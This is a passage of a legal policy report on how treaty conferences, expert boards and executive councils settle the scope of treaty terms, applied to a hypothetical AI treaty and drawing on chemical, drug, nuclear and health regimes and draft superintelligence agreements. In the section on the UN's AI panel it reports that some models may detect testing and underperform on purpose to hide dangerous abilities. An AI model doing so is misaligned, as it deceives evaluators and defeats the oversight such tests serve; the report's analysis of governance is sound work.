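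The decision is valid, but its validity does not settle its legal effect on the ten states that voted against it. Like the whaling resolutions that lacked Japan's support, it is not a subsequent agreement. The International Law Commission's eleventh conclusion does not cover this conference, because it is an organ of an international organisation, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Under the twelfth, an organisation's practice in applying its founding treaty can contribute to interpreting that treaty. The vote therefore helps support an argument that such aerosols were never a legitimate police tool, and a court might well be persuaded. Russia can answer that most parties did not vote for the decision.

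An AI conference with the same rules could adopt, over the home state's objection, an understanding that "system" includes coordinated copies. This would be useful because it would give the other parties a common position and make it awkward for the home state to describe its reading as the normal one. It would not, however, oblige the company to switch anything off.

### White asbestos

Under the Rotterdam Convention of 1998, listing a chemical does not ban it, but a country that exports it must respect the importing country's decision on whether to accept it. An expert committee checks whether a chemical meets the convention's criteria, and the parties then meet to decide whether to add it to the list, Annex III. Each addition requires consensus.

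The committee found that chrysotile, or white asbestos, met the criteria for listing, and the conference first considered listing it in 2006. A few governments objected, including Canada, which exported it at the time. Canada dropped its opposition in 2012, but other parties, including the major producers Russia and Kazakhstan, continued to object. The conference again failed to list chrysotile in 2025, and because it meets every two years, its next opportunity is in 2027. As of December 2026, chrysotile remains unlisted about twenty years after the conference first considered it, although the other forms of asbestos are on the list.

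In this report's terms, the experts made a classification decision and the conference refused to make the amendment that should have followed. Interpretation cannot get around the refusal, because Annex III names its chemicals individually and nobody can read "crocidolite", which is blue asbestos, to include white asbestos. Several parties have proposed allowing a three-fourths vote when consensus fails, but that would require amending the convention itself, and the parties have not adopted such an amendment.

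Listing requires only that buyers receive information and have a chance to refuse, but a handful of states that profit from the trade have denied that to the rest. The objectors would say that consensus protected them from a duty they had not accepted, but their argument is weaker because the duty is so light. If an AI treaty listed dangerous systems by consensus, the home state of the company that made a system would have the same veto, and the company might replace the system twice before the next conference.

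### Written powers to interpret

Drafters can avoid much of this uncertainty by stating what legal effect a conference's interpretations have. Article IX:2 of the WTO's founding agreement gives the Ministerial Conference and the General Council, in which all members sit, "exclusive authority" to adopt interpretations of the WTO's agreements. Adopting one requires the votes of three-fourths of all members, so absences and abstentions in effect count as votes against. With 166 members, as in 2025, 125 would have to vote yes. The 2021 decision on chemical weapons would have failed by a wide margin under a rule like this, because it would have needed yes votes from 145 of the 193 parties.

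The same paragraph says that members may not use their power of interpretation in a way that would "undermine the amendment provisions". An amendment that changes members' rights and obligations generally binds only those that accept it, whereas an interpretation applies to all. Without the safeguard, 125 members could impose on the other 41 by interpretation what they could not impose by amendment. The clause does not explain how to tell an interpretation from an amendment, so somebody would have to decide that in a dispute. The safeguard fits the 1923 principle because it prevents the power to interpret the rules from exceeding the power to change them.

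Members adopted no interpretation under Article IX:2 in the WTO's first thirty years. They usually work by consensus, and a state that fears losing a vote can often prevent one. Their other decisions can still affect how WTO agreements are interpreted. In 2012 the WTO Appellate Body considered a decision by ministers that a "reasonable interval" before new product rules take effect normally means at least six months. It held that the decision was not an interpretation under Article IX:2, because the ministers had not followed the required procedure, but that its substance made it a subsequent agreement.

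The first binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024), gives its conference much less interpretive authority. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, and the convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It leaves out national defence, lets parties exempt national security activities, and mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use. It is therefore a poor guide to what a treaty on catastrophic risk would cover, but it shows how much interpretive authority governments have recently been willing to hand over for AI.

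Article 23 lets the parties make "specific recommendations concerning the interpretation and application" of the convention. The Council of Europe says in its explanatory report that these may suggest meanings for legal terms and are not binding, though parties should take them into account in good faith. The convention does not specify what majority is needed to adopt them. The conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force. It has no fixed timetable and meets when the Council of Europe's secretary general thinks it necessary, or when the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the parties asks.

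Changing the text is harder because the Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment and every party must then accept it before it takes effect. A single party could therefore hold up an amendment indefinitely. According to the explanatory report in the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), the drafters wanted the convention to evolve uniformly and expected major changes to come through separate protocols. If it became unclear whether the definition covered a new kind of AI, a recommendation would be the only quick response available.

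The definition is broad enough that this may seldom happen. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The explanatory report lets each party specify the definition further in its own law, as long as it does not narrow the convention's scope. Two parties could still disagree about whether a national definition narrows the scope. They would have to settle the disagreement through negotiation or other peaceful means, and the conference could help them but could not decide the question for them.

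None of these powers is in operation yet. To take effect, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification. That was by the European Union, on 15 May 2026, and it does not count toward the three because the EU is not a member state.

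### Four objectors out of 120

Suppose the invented AI treaty now has 120 parties, and someone proposes a decision that "system" includes coordinated copies of a model. 116 parties vote in favour and four vote against. One of the four is the home state of the company with the ten thousand copies. The outcome depends on the voting rule and on whether the treaty makes the conference's interpretations binding.

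| Voting rule | Is the decision adopted? | If the treaty gives interpretations no binding force | If the treaty makes interpretations binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No, if even one of the four formally objects | There is no decision | There is no decision |
| Two-thirds | Yes, with 116 votes against the 80 required | It binds nobody by itself | It binds all 120 |
| Three-fourths | Yes, with 116 votes against the 90 required | It binds nobody by itself | It binds all 120 |

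In the third column, 116 governments have voted for the wider reading but are not bound by it. The vote does not in itself create a new obligation, and it is not a subsequent agreement because four parties disagree. The 116 can promise each other to apply the wider reading, and many probably would. A court could still use the vote as a supplementary aid to interpretation, and if it adopted the wider reading, that reading would apply to the four as well.

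In the last column, the four that voted no are still bound, because they agreed to this when they joined a treaty that let a majority settle its meaning. They could still argue that the decision was really an amendment, and could cite a clause in support if the treaty had a safeguard like the WTO's. That argument would be weak against a decision on the meaning of "system", but strong if the 116 had claimed to reinterpret the figure in the annex.

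Under consensus, the four might also choose not to block the decision. If they let it through without comment, it would look like an agreement among all 120 parties, and the four would have difficulty denying it later. If they let it through but declared that they did not accept the reading, the conference would have adopted a decision without agreement in substance. A home state that wants to seem cooperative without giving anything up should prefer making such a declaration to a veto.

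Attendance can matter more than the fraction of votes required. Suppose only 60 of 120 parties come and 20 of them abstain. Under a rule of two-thirds of those present and voting, 27 votes, less than a quarter of all parties, would be enough. A rule of three-fourths of all parties would still require 90 votes, so the meeting could adopt nothing. Drafters who want binding interpretations would be wise to count all the parties, as the WTO does, because a reading that 27 states imposed on 120 would probably fail the first time a party challenged it.

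Even a binding decision adopted by 116 votes might have little effect if the four objectors are home to most of the leading AI developers. The decision would be legally sound, but its effect would depend on whether the objectors complied or left the treaty. Requiring consensus avoids that confrontation by letting them block the decision, but the ten thousand copies keep running while it is blocked.

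## Scientific advisory boards

A conference of the parties can vote on what "system" means, but its delegates need experts to establish what ten thousand copies of a model can do. Many treaties provide that expertise through a scientific advisory board or a similar committee. Some of these bodies only give advice, while others decide which proposals reach the conference.

Most scope disputes involve both a factual question about what the system can do and how reliably it can do it, and a normative question about how much danger the treaty's parties are willing to accept. Virologists and machine learning researchers know more than diplomats about the facts, but their training gives them no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear.

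### Three successes in two hundred trials

Suppose the parties to the invented treaty have agreed that the ten thousand copies are one system, and ask a board whether that system is "capable of causing catastrophic harm". The board's experts give the copies a harmless task that is about as hard as designing a pandemic virus. The copies succeed in 3 of 200 trials.

The experts can report a success rate of 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 4.3%. They can add that if the copies made 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.985^100, or about 78%. They can also judge whether repeated attempts are independent and whether the harmless task resembles the dangerous one.

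None of this determines whether a success rate of 1.5% makes a system "capable". The home state can point to 197 failures, and the other state can reply that one success might kill a million people. Even if the copies had failed in all 200 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, so somebody would have to decide how much doubt to accept. The drafters could define "capable" in advance as success in at least 1% of trials. They would also have to specify whether the best estimate or one end of the interval must reach 1%, because the interval here runs from below 1% to above it.

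Facts and norms are harder to separate when the experts design the test. They have to choose whether to switch off the company's safeguards and whether a trained biologist may help the copies. Each choice can change the result, and each depends on a view of what the treaty should guard against. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by forty experts, advises evaluators to test the deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, and "not the model alone". That is advice about measurement, but any state that wanted "system" to include the whole group would quote it. A careful board would test one copy and the group separately, report both results, and leave the parties to decide which one the treaty covers.

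### Advice that governments may ignore

The Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has advised on a scope dispute of this kind. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of certain organic chemicals "produced by synthesis". The negotiators of the 1980s were thinking mainly of the chemical processes that had produced nerve and blister agents. Industry has since increasingly used microbes and enzymes to make chemicals, and governments disagreed about whether they had to declare plants that use these methods.

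A working group of the board examined the history of the phrase and concluded that it should cover any process designed to form a chemical substance. The board endorsed this view in 2012. The OPCW's *Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (2014) explains that many of the plants this would cover might have little to do with chemical weapons, so the experts thought exemptions could be justified, for example for producers of alcoholic drinks or biofuels.

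The experts were within their expertise when they described how industry makes chemicals. But the meaning of "produced by synthesis" is a question of interpretation, and whether inspectors should spend time on breweries depends on what else they could inspect. The board partly recognised this, since it left any exemptions to the governments.

By October 2016 the governments had not acted. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Twenty-Fourth Session* (2016) records a briefing by Barbara Hedler of the secretariat, who described two technical meetings that year and an ongoing survey of the chemical industry. She told the board that more information was needed before anyone could propose a decision to the organisation's policy-making organs. Meanwhile, states kept to their own practices. Some definitions counted fermentation as a biological process but excluded fermentation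 with an enzyme catalyst, although enzymes catalyse the reactions in both. The board could point out that this distinction made no scientific sense, but it had no power to make governments abandon it.

### A recommendation before a vote

Experts have a more secure role in drug control. Two treaties, from 1961 and 1971, sort drugs into schedules, lists that determine how strictly states must control each substance. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, votes on changes to the schedules. In this report's terms, these changes are amendments, and they apply to far more states than those that vote. Before a vote, the World Health Organization (WHO) has its Expert Committee on Drug Dependence review the substance, then sends the Commission a recommendation based on the review. Under the 1961 treaty, the Commission can accept or reject the recommendation but cannot replace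 it with a different one.

In January 2019 WHO made eight recommendations on cannabis. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs postponed its decision that March, partly because the United States and other members objected, according to Health Policy Watch's *UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs Approves WHO Recommendation*. On 2 December 2020 it voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis from Schedule IV of the 1961 treaty, which lists drugs considered especially dangerous. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I, so most of the controls remained. According to UNODC's *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020), the Commission did not follow the other recommendations.

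If one of the 27 had switched sides, the vote would have been tied and the proposal would have failed. Russia had organised a bloc that opposed any change and included 15 voting members, according to the advocacy group WOLA. The United States now voted in favour and said the change was consistent with the science. WHO's recommendation was the same in both years, so the result depended on governments changing their positions.

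The 1971 treaty separates the two kinds of question more clearly. Its text, reproduced by the legal database PacLII, makes WHO's assessments "determinative as to medical and scientific matters" and requires the Commission to also bear in mind economic, social and legal factors. The 1961 treaty, which governed the vote on Schedule IV, has no such clause. A government that follows the 1971 clause honestly can still vote against controlling a drug, but it has to object on economic, social or legal grounds and can't deny that the drug is harmful. However, nobody checks whether governments vote for the permitted reasons.

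If the hypothetical treaty had a similar clause, the home state could not argue at the conference that the count of 3 successes in 200 trials was wrong. It could argue only that a 1.5% success rate is too low to justify a ban.

### A finding that opens the procedure

Under the Stockholm Convention of 2001, a committee of 31 experts designated by governments screens proposals to restrict more chemicals. The convention covers persistent organic pollutants, which last for years, build up in living things and travel far from where people release them. Any party can propose a chemical, and the committee checks it against criteria in an annex. A chemical counts as persistent, for example, if its half-life is more than two months in water or six months in soil. If the chemical fails the screening, the committee rejects the proposal. The party can resubmit it, and if the committee rejects it again,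 the conference of the parties can overrule the committee.

The parties made the normative choice when they wrote "two months" into the annex, so the experts mostly have to measure. But a chemical can also pass if there is evidence that it is "otherwise sufficiently persistent", which leaves room for judgement. After the screening, the committee decides whether the chemical is likely to do enough harm that "global action is warranted". That question is largely normative, and the convention gives it to the experts first, although the conference makes the final decision on listing.

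Such a finding can lead to a listing even when a major producer objects, as India did when the committee considered the insecticide endosulfan. The experts could not reach consensus, so they recommended listing it by a vote, and in 2011 the conference added it to the convention with exemptions for particular uses. The Rotterdam Convention's committee also recommended listing white asbestos, but that convention's conference has not listed it. Both committees could bring a chemical before their conference but could not force it to act.

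The European Union proposed listing endosulfan in 2007, and the listing came four years later. An AI treaty that borrowed the procedure would need much shorter deadlines, or a rule requiring companies to keep a system switched off once it has failed the screening.

### What an expert reading is worth in law

When experts state what a treaty means, as the chemical weapons board did, the legal effect depends first on the treaty. The International Law Commission's thirteenth conclusion gives the general position for expert bodies that are established by a treaty, have members who serve in a personal capacity, and are not organs of an international organisation. These bodies' pronouncements may "give rise to, or refer to" a subsequent agreement or subsequent practice of the parties. The Commission left open what else the pronouncements may contribute to interpretation.

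The conclusion was written mainly for the UN's human rights committees. It fits the bodies in this section less well, because the chemical weapons board and WHO's committee work inside international organisations, and governments designate the members of the pollutants committee. The reasoning behind the conclusion is still useful. Georg Nolte, the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, set it out in a 2016 UN report. As in the strike case, the experts' view does not establish an agreement unless the parties take it up.

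Nolte's example is the right to water. In 2002 a UN committee concluded that the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights implies such a right, although the relevant articles don't mention it. When the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the right in 2010, 41 states abstained. In December 2015, thirteen years after the committee's conclusion, the Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution that followed the committee's reading. Nolte thought that the 2015 resolution might reflect an agreement, provided that the consensus meant that every party accepted the reading.

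National courts have usually given the human rights committees' views considerable weight without treating them as binding. Nolte quotes two scholars who found that judges "pick and choose", calling a committee authoritative when they agree with it and stressing that its views are not binding when they don't. A government can treat the scientific advisory board of an AI agreement the same way.

A party's silence generally doesn't count as accepting what experts say, but Nolte suggests that a state may have a duty to respond to a statement addressed specifically to it. A board that announced a general view of coordinated agents could therefore expect most governments to ignore it. If the board sent the home state a finding about the ten thousand copies and asked for a reply, that state's silence would be harder to excuse, though it still wouldn't show that the other parties agreed.

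### The UN's panel on AI

The closest counterpart for AI is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members wrote the July 2026 report. The General Assembly created it without a vote in August 2025. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They assess existing research and publish an annual summary that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

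The resolution gives the panel no power to interpret a treaty or to classify a system. It also confines the panel to non-military matters, which would limit what it could assess in a dispute over catastrophic harm. The members could assess whether terrorists might use the ten thousand copies to design a virus, but not whether an army might, even though the copies would have the same abilities in both cases.

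Even these limited powers met resistance. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and 2 abstentions. The United States called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The American delegate said her country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. The United States would presumably object far more to a panel that could rule on American companies' systems than it did to this one, which writes summaries.

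The members wrote the preliminary report in about three months, and a full one is due in 2027. They describe the preliminary text as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in every detail. Many of their findings affect whether any board could classify AI systems. Developers largely design their own safety tests, and government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. Some models may detect that they are being tested and perform worse on purpose, which would hide dangerous abilities.

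The panel also had to explain what AI is, and it describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that infer from inputs how to generate outputs. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that this wording is a political choice. The 2019 definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, referred to "human-defined objectives". The OECD's 2023 revision dropped "human-defined", and the panel left out objectives altogether. Salvaggio thinks the people who build AI have gradually disappeared from its definition, and that policies based on the panel's wording will neglect their responsibility.

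Salvaggio is right that no experiment could have produced the definition, but its effect on a treaty's scope is less clear. Under the 2019 wording, a home state could argue that a system pursuing goals nobody gave it has no "human-defined objectives" and is therefore not AI. A treaty meant to prevent catastrophe should cover such a system, and the panel's wording would. Drafters could adopt the broad definition and place duties on developers in a separate article, which would address much of Salvaggio's concern. But they should make that choice themselves, and not copy the definition on the assumption that scientists had settled it.

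### The case for giving experts the last word

Some drafters may want to go further than any of these arrangements and make a board's classification decisions final. The argument would run as follows:

1. Once the parties have settled what the treaty's words mean, the rest of a scope dispute is a matter of fact.
2. Independent experts establish such facts more reliably than diplomats or judges.
3. Experts can also act faster than a conference.
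4. If governments could overrule the experts, the home state and its allies would do so whenever a finding hurt them.

The first premise is the weakest, because "capable of causing catastrophic harm" leaves a normative choice open even after everyone accepts the test results. Drafters can try to settle that choice by writing numbers into an annex, as the Stockholm Convention does for persistence. But AI tests go out of date, unlike a measure such as half-life in water. The UN panel notes that models score almost perfectly on a growing number of these tests. A board would have to keep writing harder ones, and its choice of difficulty would partly set the threshold.

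The second premise holds only if experts can agree. A "broad consensus" is good enough for a summary of research, but a classification decision has to be yes or no. When the members were appointed, the British delegate urged them to publish how they would handle differences of opinion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says the founding resolution gives little help because governments could not agree on detailed rules. The experts could decide by majority and publish dissents, as judges do, but a vote of 21 to 19 would not be persuasive. A two-thirds rule would prevent such narrow decisions, but the treaty would then have to specify whether the company may run the system when neither side reaches two-thirds.

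Experts also need access to the system, which the company controls. The treaty could oblige the home state to secure access, and could presume that a system is dangerous until the board has tested it, so that refusing access would hurt only the company. Conflicts of interest among board members are harder to fix. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article and previously negotiated for 134 developing countries, points out that four of the UN panel's forty members work mainly for big American technology firms. Barring such people would make the board more independent but might deprive it of some of the people who best understand the largest models. A better rule would let them advise but not vote on their employer's systems or a competitor's.

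The UN panel produced its report in months, while the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment, partly because governments review the drafts and approve the summaries. Governments then find it awkward to dispute findings they have approved. A board that classified AI systems quickly would have to do without that approval.

The fourth premise raises the question of who appoints the experts. States that expected to lose from a board's findings would try to influence its membership. Ukraine has already objected to the UN panel's Russian member because of his links to state institutions, including a state-owned bank. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have some way to guide the panel, and that richer countries fiercely opposed this. The UN panel has the usual safeguards: open applications, limits on members from any one country, and disclosure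 of interests. The United States still complained that the selection was not transparent.

Finally, experts with final authority would answer to nobody. The public could not vote them out for wrongly clearing a system, and a company could not appeal if they wrongly banned one. Employers raised a similar complaint about the labour experts' authority over the right to strike. Fixed terms and published reasons help a little. The parties could also keep the power to overturn a decision by a large majority, such as three-fourths of all parties. This weakens the fourth premise only slightly, because a home state with a few allies could not reach that majority. With that safeguard, there is a good case for letting a board decide what the ten thousand copies can do, but not how much danger the parties must accept.

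## Secretariats and executive councils

An expert board can establish what ten thousand copies of a model can do, but somebody still has to act on the finding before the next conference of the parties. Drafters can give that job to a secretariat or an executive council by making a definition depend on the organ's decisions. For example, a treaty might define a "covered system" as any system on an initial list and any other system that the executive council adds. This is delegated determination, in which the treaty itself lets an organ decide what falls under a term.

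Under a delegated clause, a system is covered only once the organ decides that it is, whatever the evidence about the system. The organ can decide unwisely or exceed its powers, but it can't misclassify a system in the way it could when applying a fixed definition. Its decision doesn't need new ratifications, because states accepted the clause when they joined.

### Neptunium and americium

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its 1956 Statute defines "special fissionable material" as plutonium-239, uranium-233, uranium enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233, and any further fissionable material that the Board of Governors decides to add. The Board, the agency's executive council of 35 member states, can add materials to the definition by a majority of those present and voting.

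By the late 1990s, neptunium and americium were the two obvious candidates for the list. Both form in nuclear reactors and can undergo fission. WISE International's *Nuclear weapons from nuclear waste* reports physicist David Albright's warning that a state without nuclear weapons could accumulate significant quantities of both beyond the reach of inspectors. Because neither was on the list, a civilian plant could separate them from nuclear waste while complying with its obligations.

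The Board considered the problem in 1999 and did not add either element to the definition of special fissionable material. It judged that neptunium posed a considerably lower risk than uranium or plutonium, and that americium posed practically none at the time. It instead approved a separate monitoring scheme, under which relevant states give the agency information about separated neptunium and americium. Inspectors can also check that plants able to separate the two elements are operating as declared. According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, neither element has been added to the definition since.

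A determination would have had less effect than the Statute suggests. The glossary quotes a clause from the agency's standard inspection agreement with a state, under which any later addition to the list takes effect "only upon acceptance by the State". The Board could therefore have changed the definition quickly and then waited years for governments to accept it one by one, and a government that wanted to stockpile neptunium could have refused. This is probably one reason WISE International expected an addition to take time. The monitoring scheme also depended on cooperation but required less of each state.

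An AI council could similarly ask states to report every deployment of more than a thousand coordinated copies, without deciding whether a group of copies is one "system". It would then learn how common such groups are and what they do before anyone had to settle that question. But reporting doesn't stop a dangerous deployment, and the Board could wait only because it thought the danger was small.

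### Mpox

WHO gives a similar power to one person, its director-general. Under the International Health Regulations, a "public health emergency of international concern" is an extraordinary event "which is determined" to pose a risk to other states through the spread of disease and potentially to require a coordinated response. The director-general makes that determination and must consider, among other things, the advice of an emergency committee of experts, information from the affected state, scientific evidence and the risk to human health.

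In 2022 mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, began spreading in dozens of countries that had rarely seen it. In June WHO's emergency committee advised against declaring an emergency. It met again on 21 July but could not reach consensus, with nine members against a declaration and six in favour. Two days later Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency anyway. By then WHO had counted more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories, and five deaths.

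The members who opposed a declaration pointed out that few patients became severely ill and that the outbreak was largely confined to men who have sex with men, whom a declaration might stigmatise. Those in favour thought the event plainly met the definition. Much of this disagreement was normative, since the case numbers did not determine how serious an event must be to count as "extraordinary". Tedros overrode the small majority who opposed a declaration, which no director-general had done before.

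The decision took two days, partly because it bound states to very little. A declaration lets the director-general issue temporary recommendations on matters such as surveillance and travel, but governments do not have to follow them, and they expire after three months unless the director-general renews them. States would hardly have let one official close their borders as freely. An AI secretariat that could only publish a warning about the ten thousand copies might act as quickly, but the company could ignore the warning.

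### A draft agreement on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stronger secretariat. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Their draft would create a secretariat called the Coalition Technical Body, led by a director-general, and an Executive Council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. They present the text as an illustration for negotiators to revise, so some gaps are to be expected, but no other proposal for an AI treaty shows as concretely what delegation would involve.

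Article II of the draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can test for that safely, so the draft relies on training compute. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ceiling for further training of existing models is 10^23. If a run breaks these limits without the technical body's authorisation, the parties must assume that its aim is superintelligence. The draft has no procedure for rebutting this assumption.

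Article II also settles two of the earlier disputes about counting. A training run includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. The operation count is the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the total number of operations in whatever format the developer used, so a company could not lower its count by switching to 8-bit numbers, as it might under Miotti's treaty.

Under Article III, if "inaction poses a security risk," the director-general can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that states must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research. A change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, where each member has a veto, approves it.

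It is unclear whether a member also has to wait thirty days to object. Another paragraph of Article III gives every Council member a veto over all the technical body's decisions, and Washington or Beijing could use it to cancel an emergency change on the first day. The other side would reply that a fixed thirty-day term makes little sense if either government can end it at once. The commentary suggests that the veto is immediate, since it describes the body's rapid decisions as subject to one, but drafters could settle the point by adding a sentence.

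Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would "materially advance" progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification. Its examples include more efficient training methods. A Research Controls division, to which every party sends a representative, sorts this research into a controlled category, which states must monitor, and a prohibited one. The same division may also "interpret and clarify" the categories and modify their definition.

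Suppose researchers find a better way to coordinate thousands of copies of an old model without retraining it. None of the examples in Article VIII plainly covers this, but the general phrase might. The division could call its ruling a clarification, which has no expiry date, or a modification, which has to follow Article III and, if made as an emergency change, would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval. An official who expects a veto would have good reason to call every ruling a clarification. The Council might still be able to block the ruling with its general veto, but it would have to notice the ruling and treat it as a decision.

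The procedure also has a gap. Article VIII refers modifications to "the process described in Article III", but Article VIII is missing from Article III's list of articles under which the technical body can propose ordinary changes. Only the thirty-day clause mentions research boundaries. The omission looks like a slip, because an earlier draft included Article VIII. A government that disliked a permanent change to the research rules could still argue that the director-general has only the temporary power.

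Under Article XI, any party can raise a concern about another's conduct, including an "ambiguous situation". The other party must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and clarify within five days. Scher and colleagues adapted this from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and think even five may prove too long. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the complaining party can ask the Executive Council to help resolve the matter. The Council, which has no deadline, can find a violation, demand extra monitoring, require a state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

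### What two vetoes do

The Council takes all "proactive" decisions by consensus, and a proposal without consensus fails.

Either government can end an expansion of the agreement's scope. If the director-general lowers the threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 because a new training method has made smaller models dangerous, the old figure returns on day 31 unless both governments approve the change. Raising the threshold also requires both to approve, which protects the agreement from being weakened. But the power to block a lower threshold is likely to matter more, because a fixed threshold permits more capable models as training methods improve. The draft tries to slow that improvement by restricting research, so how well a deadlocked Council would cope depends on whether those restrictions work.

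More members would mean more vetoes. If each member independently had a 10% chance of objecting to an emergency change, the change would have an 81% chance of passing on a council of two (0.9^2) and a 59% chance on a council of five (0.9^5). Real governments don't decide independently, but adding members with vetoes can never make approval easier.

Second, an accused member can block a finding against itself. The draft does not require the United States to abstain when the Council considers an American training run. A surprise inspection of a suspected site, called a challenge inspection, also needs consensus. Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the requesting state nor the state to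 be inspected may vote.

Even if a finding were blocked, China could reach its own conclusion about the American run, because each of the two governments would have inspectors at approved training sites and would receive all of the technical body's information. Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes, on "credible evidence" of activities aimed at superintelligence. Such actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, but they do not need the Council's permission. The Council reviews them afterwards, again by consensus, so a member that launched a strike could block a finding that it was unjustified.

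This gives the compute thresholds far more weight than a technical definition usually has. Suppose a laboratory is training a model with 8 × 10^21 operations, which needs no authorisation, and the director-general lowers the monitoring threshold to 5 × 10^21. The run is now over the threshold and unauthorised, so Article II presumes that it aims at superintelligence, which is the aim Article XII requires. The laboratory's state can protect itself by halting and reporting the run, as Article IV requires, and it would make no sense to bomb a laboratory over a model that small. But a state that never received the notice, or doubted that the change was valid, would be in danger.

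Third, other parties can be bound by amendments they did not approve. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect "upon consensus of the Executive Council". The Council must circulate its proposals with an explanation, and other parties may recommend amendments, but the Council can ignore their recommendations. According to the commentary, amendments need "substantial support from the parties", but the text requires the support of only two. If the United States and China agreed to exempt their own military laboratories, the other parties would have no vote.

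Parties also could not easily leave the treaty. A party may withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give up or disable its larger clusters of AI chips, and it can still face Protective Actions. The Vienna Convention's default rule on amendments would not protect a party that objected to one, because the treaty's own procedure takes precedence.

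Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that the United States and China lead in AI, that no agreement would work without them, and that two governments can revise a text faster than a hundred. These are reasonable grounds for the two countries to sign, but they give Brazil or India less reason to do so, apart from the access to AI chips that the draft offers only to members.

### The earlier version

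An earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute. The draft has almost the same definitions, thresholds and thirty-day clause, but distributes the power to decide much more widely. A conference of all the parties elects ten of the Executive Council's members and can revise the annexes on the Council's recommendation.

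| Decision | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the Executive Council | 15 states: the UN Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected ones | The United States and China at first |
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Consensus if possible, otherwise a majority of those present and voting after 24 hours | Every member must agree |
| Approving a challenge inspection | Majority | Every member must agree |
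| Finding a violation | Majority | Every member must agree |
| Amending the main text | Every party must accept, or none may reject within 90 days if the Council recommends it | The Council alone, by consensus |

In the earlier version, an accused state cannot protect itself with its own vote. The Council needs ten of its fifteen members for a quorum, so six votes could be enough to make an emergency change permanent, even if the United States and China voted against it. This prevents states from vetoing changes out of self-interest, but it would probably also keep both countries from joining.

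The two drafts err in opposite directions on amendments. The earlier one protects every state from unwanted obligations, but it lets one small party block a change that all the others consider urgent. The 90-day rule makes this somewhat less likely, because a government has to object actively. Neither draft uses the obvious intermediate rule, which would require a large majority of all parties that includes the main AI powers.

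### Designation under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act already contains a procedure of this kind. The Act is legislation, not an agreement limited to catastrophic risk, and it excludes military uses, but it also has to classify AI models that keep changing. As adopted in 2024, it puts extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, or whose impact is comparable, so the definition changes as the technology advances.

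The procedure has several steps:

1. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will.
2. The company can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument.
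3. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts, which it does not have to follow.
4. The company can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation, if it has new reasons.
5. It can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Going to court doesn't suspend the designation, although the judges can order a suspension.

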